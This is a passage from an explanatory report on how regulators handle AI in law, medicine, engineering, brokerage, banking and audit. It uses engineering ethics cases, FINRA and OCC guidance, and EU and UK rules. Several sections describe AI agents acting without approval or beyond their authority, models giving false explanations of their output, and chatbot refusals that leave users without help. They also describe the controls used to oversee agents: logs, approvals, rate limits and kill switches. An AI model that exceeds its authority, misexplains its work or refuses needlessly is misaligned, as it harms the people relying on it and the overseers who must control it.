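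The New York State Senate amended the bill on 26 May 2026, and its *Senate Bill S7263A* (2025) now lists the professions covered. The bill went to the Senate Rules Committee on 5 June and had not passed by September, according to LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025). If it does not pass before the two-year session ends this month, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### People with nobody else to ask

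Bad advice can cause severe harm. A Florida pastor is suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT mixed health advice with spiritual guidance and led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs (Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). The social workers' association in Nevada welcomes the state's ban on broader grounds, saying that companies were offering "therapy" without credentials, oversight or accountability (NASW-NV's *AI regulation in Nevada*).

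On the other side, Reason Foundation's *Nevada's ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* argues that the ban could deny people a safe and effective new treatment. That assumes the treatment is safe and effective, which is disputed. Social workers, for their part, have an interest in keeping AI out of their work. Nevada's law has no exception for a therapy chatbot that does well in a proper trial, so a company could not offer one there even with good evidence. An exception for supervised trials, like Utah's for prescribing, would improve the law.

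In law, many people already use AI because they have no lawyer. Kalish cites two studies in which detection software flagged AI writing in over 18% of court filings by people representing themselves, though the figure is rough because such software makes mistakes. Some of these filings waste other people's time, as Dela Torre's allegedly did. Others presumably come from people with a good case who can't afford a lawyer.

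Dela Torre's lawyer had already given her an answer, which the court's ruling confirmed, and his letters were in the conversation. If ChatGPT had declined to judge him and suggested a second lawyer, she would have lost very little. Refusing does much more harm when a tenant faces eviction on Friday and can't afford a lawyer, because she may miss the hearing.

A refusal alone might not have helped the pastor either. If he described symptoms of a clot, he needed to hear that they could be dangerous and that he should go to hospital at once. That is tailored medical advice, and a chatbot should give it. So a rule for emergencies should require the chatbot to send the person to urgent care and explain why, even if it refuses to discuss treatment.

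Outside emergencies, refusal works best when somebody is ready to take over. Utah's prescribing software can pass a difficult case to a doctor, and a client whose engineer refuses to seal a design can usually hire another. A general chatbot usually has nobody to pass the user to. States could require companies that sell AI health advice to keep a nurse on call for the questions their software declines. The companies would probably recover the cost by charging users, though, and many of those users came to the chatbot because they could not afford a professional.

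## The engineer's seal on AI-assisted designs

American engineers must refuse to seal some designs even when the drawings contain no mistakes. A seal is a stamp with the engineer's name and licence number. By applying it, she takes responsibility for the engineering and certifies that she was in responsible charge of the work, meaning that she directly controlled and supervised it. The lawyers who cited invented cases could have met their duty by reading the cases before they filed, but an engineer who reads every line of a finished design may still have no right to seal it. This creates a difficulty now that software can produce a whole design before she has seen any of it.

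### Taking part in the design

North Carolina's licensing board, NCBELS, has made responsible charge a binding duty. Its *Rules of Professional Conduct* (2023) requires an engineer to have the authority to change or reject the work while it is in progress and at the end. She must know the work's scope and limits, and be able to answer questions about the engineering decisions in enough detail to show she understands them. If anyone doubts that she was in responsible charge, she has to prove it, so she needs to keep her calculations and drawings.

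The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), a membership body whose ethics opinions do not bind the licensing boards, has a stricter definition of responsible charge. NSPE's *Responsible Charge* defines it as taking an active part "from conception to completion", which excludes reviewing drawings afterwards without having been involved in the design.

NSPE's *Responsible Charge and Sealing Drawings* applies this idea to a pipe repair project. A public agency's staff chose a repair method for each stretch of underground pipe, and a consulting firm turned those choices into drawings. The agency asked the firm's engineer to seal them. He was qualified to design such repairs and had reviewed the drawings, but the agency had never given him the data on the pipes' condition. NSPE's Board of Ethical Review concluded that sealing the drawings would be unethical, and warned agencies against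 expecting "plan-stamping". The conclusion would presumably be the same if an AI program had chosen the repair methods.

This matters even if the drawings are correct, because a drawing shows what the designer chose but not what she rejected or why. A plan to line an old pipe looks sensible to a reviewer who doesn't know that the pipe has collapsed.

### A careful report and a careless design

NSPE's main opinion on AI is Case 24-2, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, which HI PE Matters (2025), a newsletter for engineers in Hawaii, listed as new in September 2025. In the case, a client wanted an environmental engineer to write a report on a groundwater contaminant and draw up plans for changes to the groundwater infrastructure at the same site. The mentor who used to check her drafts had retired, so she used AI for both jobs.

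She entered the client's information into an AI program and got a draft report after a few prompts. She checked the key facts against journal articles and ran searches to make sure the wording was not copied. Then she sealed the draft and sent it without mentioning AI. The client was satisfied, but remarked that it read as if two different people had written it.

She drafted the plans with an AI tool that was new to the market and new to her. It generated the layouts and technical specifications, which she reviewed only cursorily, adjusting a few elements to suit the site. The client found misaligned dimensions and missing safety features that local regulations required. She was lucky that the client could spot these problems, since many people hire engineers because they lack the expertise to do so themselves.

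The Board of Ethical Review found her use of AI for the report partly ethical. She was competent in the subject and had checked the text thoroughly, but she had put the client's private information into the AI program without asking first and had left out technical citations. On the plans, the board ruled that AI drafting tools are not unethical in themselves, but that she had failed to keep responsible charge over the tool and its output. It also ruled that she had no duty to tell the client about the AI unless her contract required it.

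The board's reasoning on confidentiality is a bit muddled. It called the program "open-source" and treated uploading data to it much like making the data public. Open-source means that anyone can inspect and reuse the software's code, and an engineer can often run such software on her own computer without sending the client's data anywhere. Who receives the data and what the provider may do with it matter more, as the American judges who ruled on chatbot records recognised. The board was still right that the engineer needed permission if the data went to an outsider.

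### Supervising an AI program like an intern

The board compared AI to an engineering intern to explain what the engineer should have done with the plans. An engineer who gives an intern a problem sets guidelines and constraints for the solution. She challenges what the intern proposes and accepts it only when she understands it and is satisfied that it meets professional standards.

The comparison helps explain how an engineer can take part in a design that AI drafts. Before the program draws anything, she could tell it how much space workers need around a pump and which safety rules apply at the site. She could reject its first layout and change the constraints. She would have made the main engineering decisions herself, even if the program did all the drawing.

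But an intern is easier to supervise. He can say that he was unsure about a valve, and a supervisor who has seen ten of his drawings knows roughly where he makes mistakes. The engineer in Case 24-2 had no such experience with her drafting tool. An AI program will also generate an explanation of its output if she asks, but the explanation may be false, as the solicitors in the *Cork* case discovered.

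It is less clear whether a thorough check of the finished plans would have been enough. The board criticised her for "insufficient review", which suggests that it might have been. Yet its opinion also quotes the definition under which reviewing finished drawings does not amount to responsible charge. The report passed this part of the test even though she checked the text only after the AI had written it. Perhaps the difference is that the AI mostly supplied words for the report but made engineering decisions for the plans. That distinction would be useful, but the board does not draw it.

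The confusion goes back to 1986, when the board considered the case of a chief engineer who sealed his staff's plans without checking them in detail because his firm had too many projects. The board called this unethical and suggested that an engineer had to do all the work on any plans he sealed. Many engineers objected that hardly anyone in the profession worked that way.

In Case 90-6, *Use Of CADD System*, NSPE's board considered plans drawn with computer-aided drafting software and relaxed the 1986 standard. An engineer could seal such plans, whether she or her staff had drawn them, as long as she checked and reviewed them "in some detail". The board explained that its code must reflect prevailing practice and not impose an impossible standard. It also anticipated AI, and warned that engineers might adopt a computer's solution without fully understanding it because they trusted the system.

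Case 24-2 relies on this 1990 decision, but drafting software in 1990 mostly drew what an engineer had already decided. The standard might also weaken again if most engineers begin sealing AI designs after a quick look and then tell the board, as their predecessors did, that its rule is out of touch with practice.

### Whether to tell the client

The opinion contradicts itself on disclosure. The ruling compares AI with other design software and finds no ethical duty to disclose its use, but the discussion just before it concludes that AI "fundamentally shaped the report and design documents, warranting disclosure" under the code's rule on giving credit for engineering work. That rule is mandatory, so it is hard to see how disclosure could be both warranted under it and optional. The ruling ends by advising engineers to consider disclosure when AI plays a significant role.

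The ruling makes more sense than the argument about credit. Engineers give credit to avoid passing off other people's work as their own, but a drafting program has no reputation to protect. The client's interests are a better reason for disclosure, because a client who knows that AI drafted the plans may review them more closely or ask how the engineer checked them.

In practice, the board's ruling on confidentiality may lead an engineer to disclose her use of AI anyway, because she can hardly get a client's permission to put its data into an outside AI program without mentioning the program. The ruling that she need not disclose AI use would then matter mainly when she runs the software on her own computers or gives it only public data.

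### North Carolina's guidelines

NCBELS's *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services*, which the board approved on 16 July 2025, apply responsible charge to AI in more detail. Engineers must keep records of the data they give an AI program, its outputs, and how they assessed the tool and validated the results. These records are for the board's benefit, but they also help engineers, who have to prove that they were in charge. The guidelines do not tell engineers to inform their clients.

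Under one scope rule, engineers should not use AI on projects in which they lack competence established through education and experience. NSPE's *Use Of CD-ROM For Highway Design* (Case 98-3), an older ethics opinion, illustrates the reason. A chemical engineer with no construction experience receives an advertisement for a CD-ROM promising that he can design a highway by clicking on a "Highways" window. He orders the disc and starts offering to design facilities, which the Board of Ethical Review found unethical.

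The CD-ROM probably could not have produced a decent highway design. Today's AI would produce a much more convincing one, but the chemical engineer would be no better at noticing that water will collect on the bends. Better software therefore makes this rule more important, at least while a human seal is the main safeguard.

The guidelines' most unusual requirement is that the engineer "be capable of reproducing the output independently from any AI program". *Rules of Professional Conduct* (Evans, 2026), a set of training slides for engineers, shortens this to "Work must be reproducible without AI". How well the requirement works depends on what the AI has produced.

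### A beam, a computer model and a layout

Suppose an AI program sizes a steel beam that spans 6 metres between two walls and carries 10 kilonewtons per metre. Engineers use the bending moment to measure how much bending the beam must resist. If the beam simply rests on the walls, the largest moment is *wL*²/8, where *w* is the load per metre and *L* is the span. That gives 10 × 6²/8, or 45 kilonewton-metres. If the program wrongly assumed that the walls clamp the beam's ends, it would use *wL*²/12, get 30, and might choose a beam a third too weak.

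An engineer can redo this calculation in a couple of minutes, and she will catch the mistake if she thinks about how the walls support the beam. North Carolina's requirement works well here.

A finite-element model is harder to check because nobody can reproduce it by hand. It divides a structure into small pieces, often thousands, and solves equations for how they push and pull on each other. The engineer could rebuild the model in conventional structural software, which is not AI, but this might take days and achieve little. If she copies the AI's assumptions about loads and supports, she will also copy any mistakes in them.

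She could learn more from a few quick checks. If a floor measures 20 by 30 metres and carries 5 kilonewtons per square metre, the total load is 3,000 kilonewtons, and the forces in the columns under it must add up to the same figure. If they add up to 2,700, the model is missing some of the load. The total can be correct even when the model assigns load to the wrong columns, so she should also estimate the load on a few columns separately. With columns every 5 metres in both directions, one in the middle supports about 25 square metres of floor and should carry roughly 125 kilonewtons. If the model gives 60, she needs to find out why.

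The rule is hardest to apply to an AI-generated layout. There may be hundreds of acceptable ways to arrange the pipes, pumps and access paths on a groundwater site. An engineer who started from a blank page would almost certainly draw a different layout from the AI's, and the AI might too if asked again. The board presumably means that she must be able to design an adequate layout herself and explain why this one works. A literal reading can't be right, because it would bar her from using any layout she could not reproduce, including a human colleague's.

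### Verification instead of reproduction

Independent verification would serve the same purpose as reproduction in most cases, and it would suit layouts and models much better. Reproduction is supposed to catch errors and show that the engineer understands the work. She can catch errors without reproducing the output from scratch, and North Carolina already has a separate rule on competence.

Verification also allows designs that an engineer would not have found herself. An AI program might compare 50,000 versions of a roof truss and pick the lightest. The engineer might never have thought of that version, but she can use ordinary methods to calculate whether each part is strong enough. A rule that she must be able to reproduce the output seems to discourage one of the best uses of AI in engineering.

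There are two good arguments for having an engineer reproduce the AI's design. An engineer who works out her own answer first is less likely to talk herself into accepting the AI's. Checking a layout against a list of requirements also finds only the problems on the list, while someone who has tried to design the site may notice that a delivery lorry can't turn round. Both arguments suggest that she should make a rough estimate or sketch before she looks at the AI's output, but they don't require her to be able to reproduce the whole design.

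"Verification" can also mean very little, since the engineer in Case 24-2 could have used the word for her cursory review. A useful rule would require a competent engineer to check the output by a method independent of the AI program that produced it, and to record what she checked and what she found. A second AI program could help, but it may make the same wrong assumption about the walls.

### What other regulators ask

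NCEES, the national council of American licensing boards, adopted a position statement on AI at its August 2025 meeting, according to its *Licensure Exchange* (2025). Under statement 6.10, engineers keep responsibility for their decisions, may not use AI to practise outside their competence, and must independently check AI output before using it. They should also document methods, data sources and assumptions so that others can verify the results. The statement does not call for engineers to reproduce the output or tell clients about AI.

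It does not bind anyone by itself, and it urges the boards to write their own guidelines or rules. The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors sent engineers the full text in January, with a letter explaining that Idaho had not adopted it into law or rule (*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying*, 2026). An Idaho engineer who skips the independent checks therefore does not break a rule on AI, though she may still be negligent if the design is bad. None of the motion titles for the council's August 2026 meeting mentions AI, but many give only the number of the section to amend (NCEES, *Action Items and Conference Reports*, 2026).

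Canadian provinces regulate their own engineers, and their guidance on disclosing AI use differs. Engineers and Geoscientists BC's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Professional Practice* (2024), which Ontario's regulator has also adopted, does not explicitly require engineers to disclose AI use, but suggests that they consider telling clients about the risks. PEGNL's *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work* (2026), from the regulator in Newfoundland and Labrador, requires disclosure wherever AI materially influences the work. That threshold seems sensible because it covers an AI-generated design but probably not punctuation corrections.

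British Columbia applies a similar threshold to records. An engineer who uses AI to correct her grammar and then reviews the text may not need to document that use. If AI produces results or makes design decisions, she must document this as fully as if she had done the calculations herself, and keep the records for at least ten years after the project ends. For high-risk work, a separate engineer must independently review the work. This safeguard is stronger than any in North Carolina's AI guidelines, because the second engineer has not spent a week working with the AI's design.

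Some of the Canadian advice suits older software better than language models. British Columbia suggests testing a program on a textbook problem with a known answer, and *Guidance for Registrants Regarding the Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025), from Alberta's regulator, APEGA, tells engineers to treat AI results like those from calculators or lookup tables. A calculator that multiplies correctly today will still do so tomorrow, but a language model may size one beam correctly and get the next one wrong, so a successful test is weaker evidence that its later answers will be correct.

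British Columbia also tells engineers not to rely on AI for projects with safety or environmental risks unless they understand the reasoning behind the output. Taken literally, this might rule out language models for most structural work, because even their developers only partly understand them. Newfoundland and Labrador takes a more practical approach, requiring engineers who can't inspect how a tool works to compensate with more human review and independent verification. Firms there must also audit their AI systems regularly, and an engineer who faces discipline cannot blame the software.

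### When an engineer must refuse to seal

A developer might bring an engineer a full set of AI-generated plans for a small warehouse and offer her $500 to seal them. She should refuse, even if she reads the plans and finds nothing wrong, because she did not direct the design. If she knows nothing about warehouses, she must refuse for that reason too.

She could offer to take on the job properly, by getting the soil data, working through the main decisions herself and changing whatever she disagrees with. This would cost the developer far more than $500. NSPE's phrase "from conception to completion" might seem to rule this out, since the design began with the AI. North Carolina's rule is more flexible and lets an engineer take over when the original one is unavailable, provided she has full knowledge and control of the work. The rule does not address plans that never had an engineer, but the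 same approach seems reasonable.

If the plans fall short of engineering standards and the developer still insists on a seal, NSPE's code requires the engineer to notify the authorities and withdraw. Without the notice, the developer could quietly take the same plans to a less careful engineer. In North Carolina, she must also report another engineer to the board if she has reason to believe he broke its rules, which would include sealing plans he did not supervise.

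Engineers can't refuse to seal a design whenever they feel uneasy. In NSPE's *Refusing to Sign/Seal Construction*, the Board of Ethical Review assumed that an engineer had been in responsible charge of some construction documents and found it unethical for him to refuse to seal them. By the same reasoning, an engineer who has properly directed an AI-assisted design should not refuse to seal it just because AI drew it.

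### No discipline case about AI so far

The use of AI does not appear to have decided any published discipline case against an engineer. Courts have issued many rulings on invented citations, but this difference does not show that engineers are more careful than lawyers.

NCEES's national database of disciplinary actions is incomplete because several state boards have not sent it anything for years. A board can also punish a bad design without asking how the engineer produced it. FBPE's *Vandin Calitu, PE* summarises a 2024 Florida case in which the state board issued a reprimand and a $1,000 fine over materially deficient plans for a house. The summary does not mention AI, but the negligence charge could have been exactly the same if AI had drawn the plans.

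Engineering mistakes are also harder to find than invented court cases, which the other side's lawyer can look up in minutes. Members of the public brought 47% of North Carolina's engineering cases in the 2025 fiscal year, according to Evans, while other engineers brought 21% and inspections departments only 5%. Most members of the public can't check a beam calculation, and a beam that is a third too weak may stand for years before it has to carry heavy snow.

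The boards' clearest enforcement problem with AI so far is forgery. Evans reports that people have used AI to create fraudulent documents, and that freelancers on sites such as Upwork and Fiverr sell engineering work under false credentials, often using real engineers' licence numbers. Many of these freelancers are overseas, and North Carolina's board has asked the state's Attorney General for help. Rules about responsible charge don't stop people who never had a licence. Evans suggests that engineers may eventually have to use only authenticated electronic seals, which would let a building department confirm that the named engineer sealed the plans.

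## Brokers and banks: supervising AI agents and models

An engineer may have to prove to her licensing board that she directed a design, but in finance the firm must provide most of the proof. A brokerage or bank must supervise its staff and software, keep records of what they did, and show both to the examiners who inspect it. These inspections are a real advantage over engineering, where boards depend heavily on complaints.

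### What American brokers must supervise and keep

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a not-for-profit body that regulates American brokerage firms under the oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Its Rule 3110 requires each firm to have a supervisory system suited to its business, and Rule 2210 governs what firms tell the public. SEC rules set out which records firms must keep and for how long.

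In June 2024, FINRA reminded firms in Regulatory Notice 24-09 that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other tool. Its chief information officer repeated this position at a conference in October, saying that "the supervisory requirements and obligations of firms don't change because of AI," according to IT Brew's *How FINRA is using AI*.

FINRA gave more detail in its annual oversight report of December 2025. According to Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), FINRA suggests that firms log prompts and outputs, track which model version they used and when, and have people check regularly for errors and bias. If a firm uses AI to supervise its own staff, its procedures should also cover whether the model is reliable and accurate.

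Archive Intel, a record-keeping vendor, points out that the passage on prompts is a single sentence about what a firm "may want to consider". Much of the commentary has treated it as a new record-keeping duty. Archive Intel's reading is fairly credible, since a vendor would gain from the stricter one.

The report also discussed AI agents for the first time. FINRA worries that an agent may act without anyone's approval, exceed the authority its user intended, or mishandle sensitive data. It may take so many steps that nobody can reconstruct why it did something. FINRA encourages firms to monitor which systems and data an agent can reach, decide where a person must approve its actions, track what it does and limit its behaviour. These are also suggestions, and InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* noted that formal rule changes had yet to appear.

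### One recommendation written by an agent

Suppose a brokerage has an AI agent write to clients who hold too much of one company's stock. The agent finds a retired teacher with $160,000 in a single company and drafts an email recommending that she move $100,000 into a bond fund. The fund charges 3% on withdrawals made within two years. According to a March note in her file, she plans to sell $60,000 of the shares next spring to pay for a new roof.

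If she follows the advice and takes the roof money out of the fund, she will pay a charge of $1,800, even though the email reads well and spreading her money is sensible in general. Under Regulation Best Interest, the SEC's rule on recommendations to ordinary investors, the firm needs a reasonable basis to believe the advice is in this client's best interest. It can hardly have one if nobody noticed that taking out the roof money would trigger the charge.

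A firm that followed FINRA's suggestions might let the agent read client files and choose from a list of approved funds, but not send emails or place trades by itself. A broker would then read the agent's draft email with the teacher's file open. Before sending it, he could check the agent's log and see that the agent never opened the March note.

The approval FINRA requires for an email depends on how many people receive it. Covington's *FINRA Highlights Trends and Risks in Member Firms' Use of GenAI* (2025) explains that AI output can fall into different categories of communication, each with its own rules on review and retention. An email to one client is correspondence, which the firm reviews under its own procedures. If the same email goes to more than 25 retail investors within 30 days, it is a retail communication, and a principal (a licensed supervisor) must usually approve it before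 the firm sends it.

The main requirements for the teacher's email are as follows. The periods are minimums from SEC Rule 17a-4.

| Item | Approval beforehand | How long the firm keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Email to one client | Depends on the firm's review procedures | Three years |
| Same email to more than 25 retail investors in 30 days | A principal, in most cases | Three years |
| Client information behind the recommendation | None | Six years |
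| Order to sell the shares | The client, unless she has given the firm discretion to trade | Three years |
| Agent's prompts, model version and log of steps | None | No period specific to AI |

Firms should be careful about deleting items in the last row, because a broker's instruction to an agent about what to recommend might count as an internal business communication, which the firm would have to keep for three years.

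The threshold of 25 investors made sense when firms sent everyone the same letter. An agent can write a different email to each of a thousand clients, and a firm might argue that each email is correspondence and needs no principal's approval. Yet every email could recommend the same unsuitable fund. A principal could prevent this by approving the agent's instructions and its list of funds before it writes to anyone.

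FINRA may soon drop its general requirement that a principal approve retail communications in advance. FINRA (2026) proposed changes to Rule 2210 in July, partly because of advances in generative AI. Under the proposal, firms would set risk-based procedures for deciding which communications need that approval, according to Quest CE's *FINRA Could Reshape How Firms Review Retail Communications*. Comments closed on 11 September. The change makes sense for a post about a savings seminar, which has little need for a licensed supervisor's approval. It is riskier for recommendations, because a firm under pressure to send more of them would decide for itself how many to check.

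The SEC's examiners could provide some check on that judgment. National Law Review's *When the Call Is Coming From Inside the Machine* reports that in the 2027 fiscal year examiners will look at how firms monitor the AI they use for trading and for complying with Regulation Best Interest, and at whether algorithms give advice that fits investors' profiles. An examiner who compared a sample of the agent's emails with client files could find the case of the teacher's roof.

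### How banks check their models

For decades, banks have used statistical models to decide on loans, so their regulators had a method for checking such software long before generative AI. American regulators set out this method, called model risk management, in 2011 guidance that the Federal Reserve numbered SR 11-7.

Suppose a bank builds a model that estimates how likely each applicant is to default on a loan. The bank first records the model, its purpose and its known limits in an inventory. Then people who did not build the model validate it. They question its assumptions, examine its data and test its predictions against the repayment records of past borrowers. Regulators want these people to provide "effective challenge", which means they need enough expertise to find faults, enough independence to report them and enough standing to get the model changed.

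Once the model is in use, the bank monitors it by comparing predictions with results. If the model gave 10,000 borrowers an average default risk of 3%, about 300 should default. Chance would usually keep the total within about 35 of that number if defaults were independent, so 420 defaults would need another explanation. The model may be wrong, or a recession may have hit many borrowers at once. In either case, the bank should adjust the model or rely on it less.

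This is an audit rule for the whole system, so nobody has to read all 10,000 decisions. It works because the bank eventually learns which borrowers repaid, whereas a doctor may never learn that an AI scribe left something out of a note. But the bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so a model that wrongly refuses good borrowers can still look excellent on the loans it approved.

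### The 2026 guidance leaves out agents

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced SR 11-7 with the joint *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). It keeps the inventory, validation, effective challenge and monitoring, but is looser. The 2011 guidance called for a review of each model at least once a year, while the new one lets the timing depend on the model. The agencies expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They promise not to criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices.

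A footnote excludes generative AI and AI agents, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving", so banks must work out their own suitable controls for them. In the same month, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) said that a joint request for information on banks' use of these technologies would follow. Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) reports that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, has called for a review of whether existing guidance on AI is "fit for the future".

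The exclusion reflects differences between agents and conventional models. A model that predicts loan defaults gives the same answer every time it gets the same application, and the bank can later compare that answer with what happened. An agent may word its reply to a customer differently each time, and the bank has no comparable outcome to check the reply against. An agent's behaviour can also change when a supplier updates the underlying model, so a single validation before launch is weaker evidence of how it will behave later. These differences also make agents harder to control, yet for more than six months banks had detailed federal guidance for conventional models and none for agents.

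The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. The title is the federal government's new term for AI. Under the framework, controls should depend on what could go wrong and how freely the system acts, rather than on how advanced it is. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) gives the OCC's example of a simple program that can start payments, which may be riskier than a sophisticated one that only drafts internal documents. An agent acting outside its approved purpose may count as a control failure even if the result looks reasonable.

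National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* explains that, in the OCC's view, a human reviewer may need expertise, information, capacity and the authority to stop an action for the review to be effective. Approving large volumes of actions can undermine the review, as seems to have happened with Cigna's insurance denials, if the complaint is right. The OCC accepts either approving an action before it happens or monitoring the system with a practical ability to intervene.

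Without other limits, a person watching an agent often can't stop it quickly enough. If an agent sends a payment every two seconds and a supervisor needs a minute to notice a problem and stop it, the agent will have sent 30 payments. A limit of five payments a minute would reduce that to about five. The OCC's suggested controls include such rate limits, kill switches and tested ways to continue the work without the agent. Banks should also be able to reconstruct important actions afterwards, which may mean keeping the inputs, the sources, each use of a software tool, and any approvals or overrides.

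All this is more specific than FINRA's advice on agents, but it does not bind banks either. The OCC says the framework creates no new requirements and that banks need not assess themselves against it. Banks will probably still prepare answers to the questions they expect from examiners. *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Khaleej Times in October, said the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC were already asking banks how they limit agents, approve and track their actions, and shut them down.

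Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reports that state agencies also supervise about 79% of American banks, and that in September their umbrella group published its own questions, document requests and risk tiers for examiners.

### Giving reasons for a refused loan

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its main regulation, an American lender that refuses a loan must tell the applicant the specific reasons, or tell her that she has a right to ask for them. The lender generally has 30 days to notify her, and it can't just say that her score was too low. The reasons let her correct a mistake or improve her chances next time, and make discrimination somewhat easier to detect.

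Suppose a woman applies for a car loan. The bank's scoring model gives her 575 points, and she needs 620. To explain the refusal, the bank can compare her points on each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed. She matches them on payment history but has 5 fewer points for time in her job and 40 fewer for credit card balances. The main reason is that her balances are too high for her credit limits. If the bank tells her this and has missed that she paid off a card in May, she can point out the mistake.

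Suppose the bank gives her application and bank statements to a language model, which recommends refusing the loan and writes that her card balances are too high. This reason is as specific as the first bank's, but it may not be what produced the refusal.

The bank could test the reason by lowering the balances in a copy of her file and running the model several times, because its answers may vary. If the model still refuses her nearly every time, the bank should not tell her that the balances were decisive. A simpler approach would be to let the scoring model decide and use the language model only to put the result into plain English.

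Adding a loan officer does not by itself ensure that a bank can explain why it refused credit. If she accepts the model's recommendation without forming her own view, she has no reasons of her own to give. The OCC's framework singles out real-time credit decisions as a use that may get closer attention. The OCC also states that AI does not change banks' legal obligations, so a bank that can't explain a refusal cannot blame the model.

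### The EU's rules on credit scoring

The EU AI Act treats software that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk, unless it is used to detect fraud. Its provider must design it to log events automatically and to let people oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its results and stop it. A bank that uses the software must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A refused applicant can ask the bank to explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision.

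The Act's general minimum for keeping logs is six months, though banks must keep them as part of the records that EU financial law already requires. Six months alone would be too short, because a borrower may default years later, when the bank would no longer have the logs to study how the system scored her.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date as 2 December 2027. Until then, applicants can rely on EU data protection law, which gives people some rights against fully automated decisions.

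The Act also generally exempts systems already on the market when the duties start, until someone significantly changes their design. This gives lenders a reason to introduce a new scoring system by November 2027 and then avoid improving it, even though good model monitoring requires them to keep improving it.

### The British approach: a named senior manager

British regulators have no AI-specific rules for finance and rely partly on the Senior Managers and Certification Regime. Under it, each senior manager at a bank or insurer has a written statement of her responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in her area and she failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it, the regulator can fine or ban her. Like an engineer's seal, this puts a named person's career at risk, but a senior manager answers for a whole department and may never see any AI output.

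Suppose a bank's AI wrongly refuses 4,000 loans. The head of lending would have to show that she had taken reasonable steps, such as arranging independent tests of the system, reading the findings and acting when complaints rose. The regime does not require her to have checked every loan, which would have been impossible. RPC's *AI in financial services* notes that proper oversight is harder to prove when nobody can explain how the system reaches its decisions, because senior managers need evidence that they understood and controlled it.

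The main gap in the regime is how much a senior manager must understand about the AI she oversees. In January 2026 the Treasury Committee, a cross-party committee of MPs, criticised the regulators' "wait and see" approach in *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026). About three quarters of British financial firms already used AI, and the committee thought this approach exposed consumers and markets to harm. According to BusinessWorld's *Britain needs ‘AI stress tests’ for financial services, lawmakers say*, the committee wanted the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) to publish detailed guidance by the end of 2026, including on how much senior managers should understand. The committee also called for stress tests of market shocks that automated systems might cause.

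The committee cannot force the regulators to do any of this. Parliament published the regulators' replies in April. Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026) reports that the FCA pointed to its extensive contact with firms, its scheme for testing AI on realistic data, and a 2024 document on how existing rules apply. Those rules include the senior managers regime and the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to deliver good outcomes for retail customers.

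The FCA has a fair case against very detailed guidance, which could be out of date within a year. But a head of lending can't learn from the regime's general wording whether she needs to understand the model's design or only its test results. The FCA could answer that question with a few worked examples, such as the 4,000 refused loans, without tying itself to any particular technology. The OCC's points about a reviewer's expertise, information, capacity and authority would be a good starting point for them.

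### Enforcement so far

No regulator appears to have penalised a broker or bank for failing to supervise a generative AI system or an agent. The SEC and the US Department of Justice have brought cases over "AI washing", in which firms mislead investors about their use of AI, but these cases do not concern how firms supervised it. AI washing is easier to prove than poor supervision, because investigators can compare the advertisement with the software.

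In July 2025 the student lender Earnest Operations agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle claims by the Massachusetts attorney general, who alleged that it had not properly tested its AI lending models for unfair discrimination and had given some applicants inaccurate reasons for refusing them. The claims were based on existing consumer protection and lending law.

Regulators have also punished poor supervision of ordinary software. In August 2012 a faulty program at the brokerage Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market and cost the firm more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The SEC fined the firm $12 million the next year for lacking adequate controls on its access to the market. The rule the SEC used does not mention AI, but it would also apply to a broker whose AI agent flooded the market with orders.

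## Auditors and consultants: documenting the AI's part in a report

Auditors check companies' accounts, and like brokers they must keep records that an inspector can examine later. Under the international standard ISA 230, an experienced auditor with no connection to the job must be able to understand from the file what the team did, what evidence it found and why it reached its conclusions.

For example, an auditor might want to know whether a furniture chain faces any expensive lawsuits. She reads a year of board minutes, finds a supplier's claim for £2 million, writes to the company's lawyers and concludes that the company has set aside enough money. Her file identifies the minutes, includes the lawyers' reply and explains her conclusion. An inspector who reads the file two years later can see what she did, even if he disagrees with her.

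### When the same prompt gives a different answer

If an auditor asks a language model to list a company's lawsuits, it may include a supplier's claim on Monday and omit it on Tuesday. An inspector who later runs the same prompt may get a different list, or may find that the developer has withdrawn that version of the model. The auditor therefore needs to keep the answer as well as the prompt.

The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates British auditors, issued its first guidance on AI, *AI in audit*, in June 2025 (FRC, 2025). Under this guidance, when a tool does audit work, the file would normally identify its version, the data and prompts the team entered, any settings they changed and how they used the output. The firm can keep general material centrally, such as why it chose the model and how it tested it, so that each team doesn't have to file the same information.

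The guidance is weakest on repeated runs, where it lets the team decide whether to document each run or only the last one. An auditor who runs a prompt five times and files the only answer that mentions no lawsuit has left out the most important evidence. Firms could require auditors to record the number of runs and keep any conflicting answers, which would take almost no effort if the software did it automatically.

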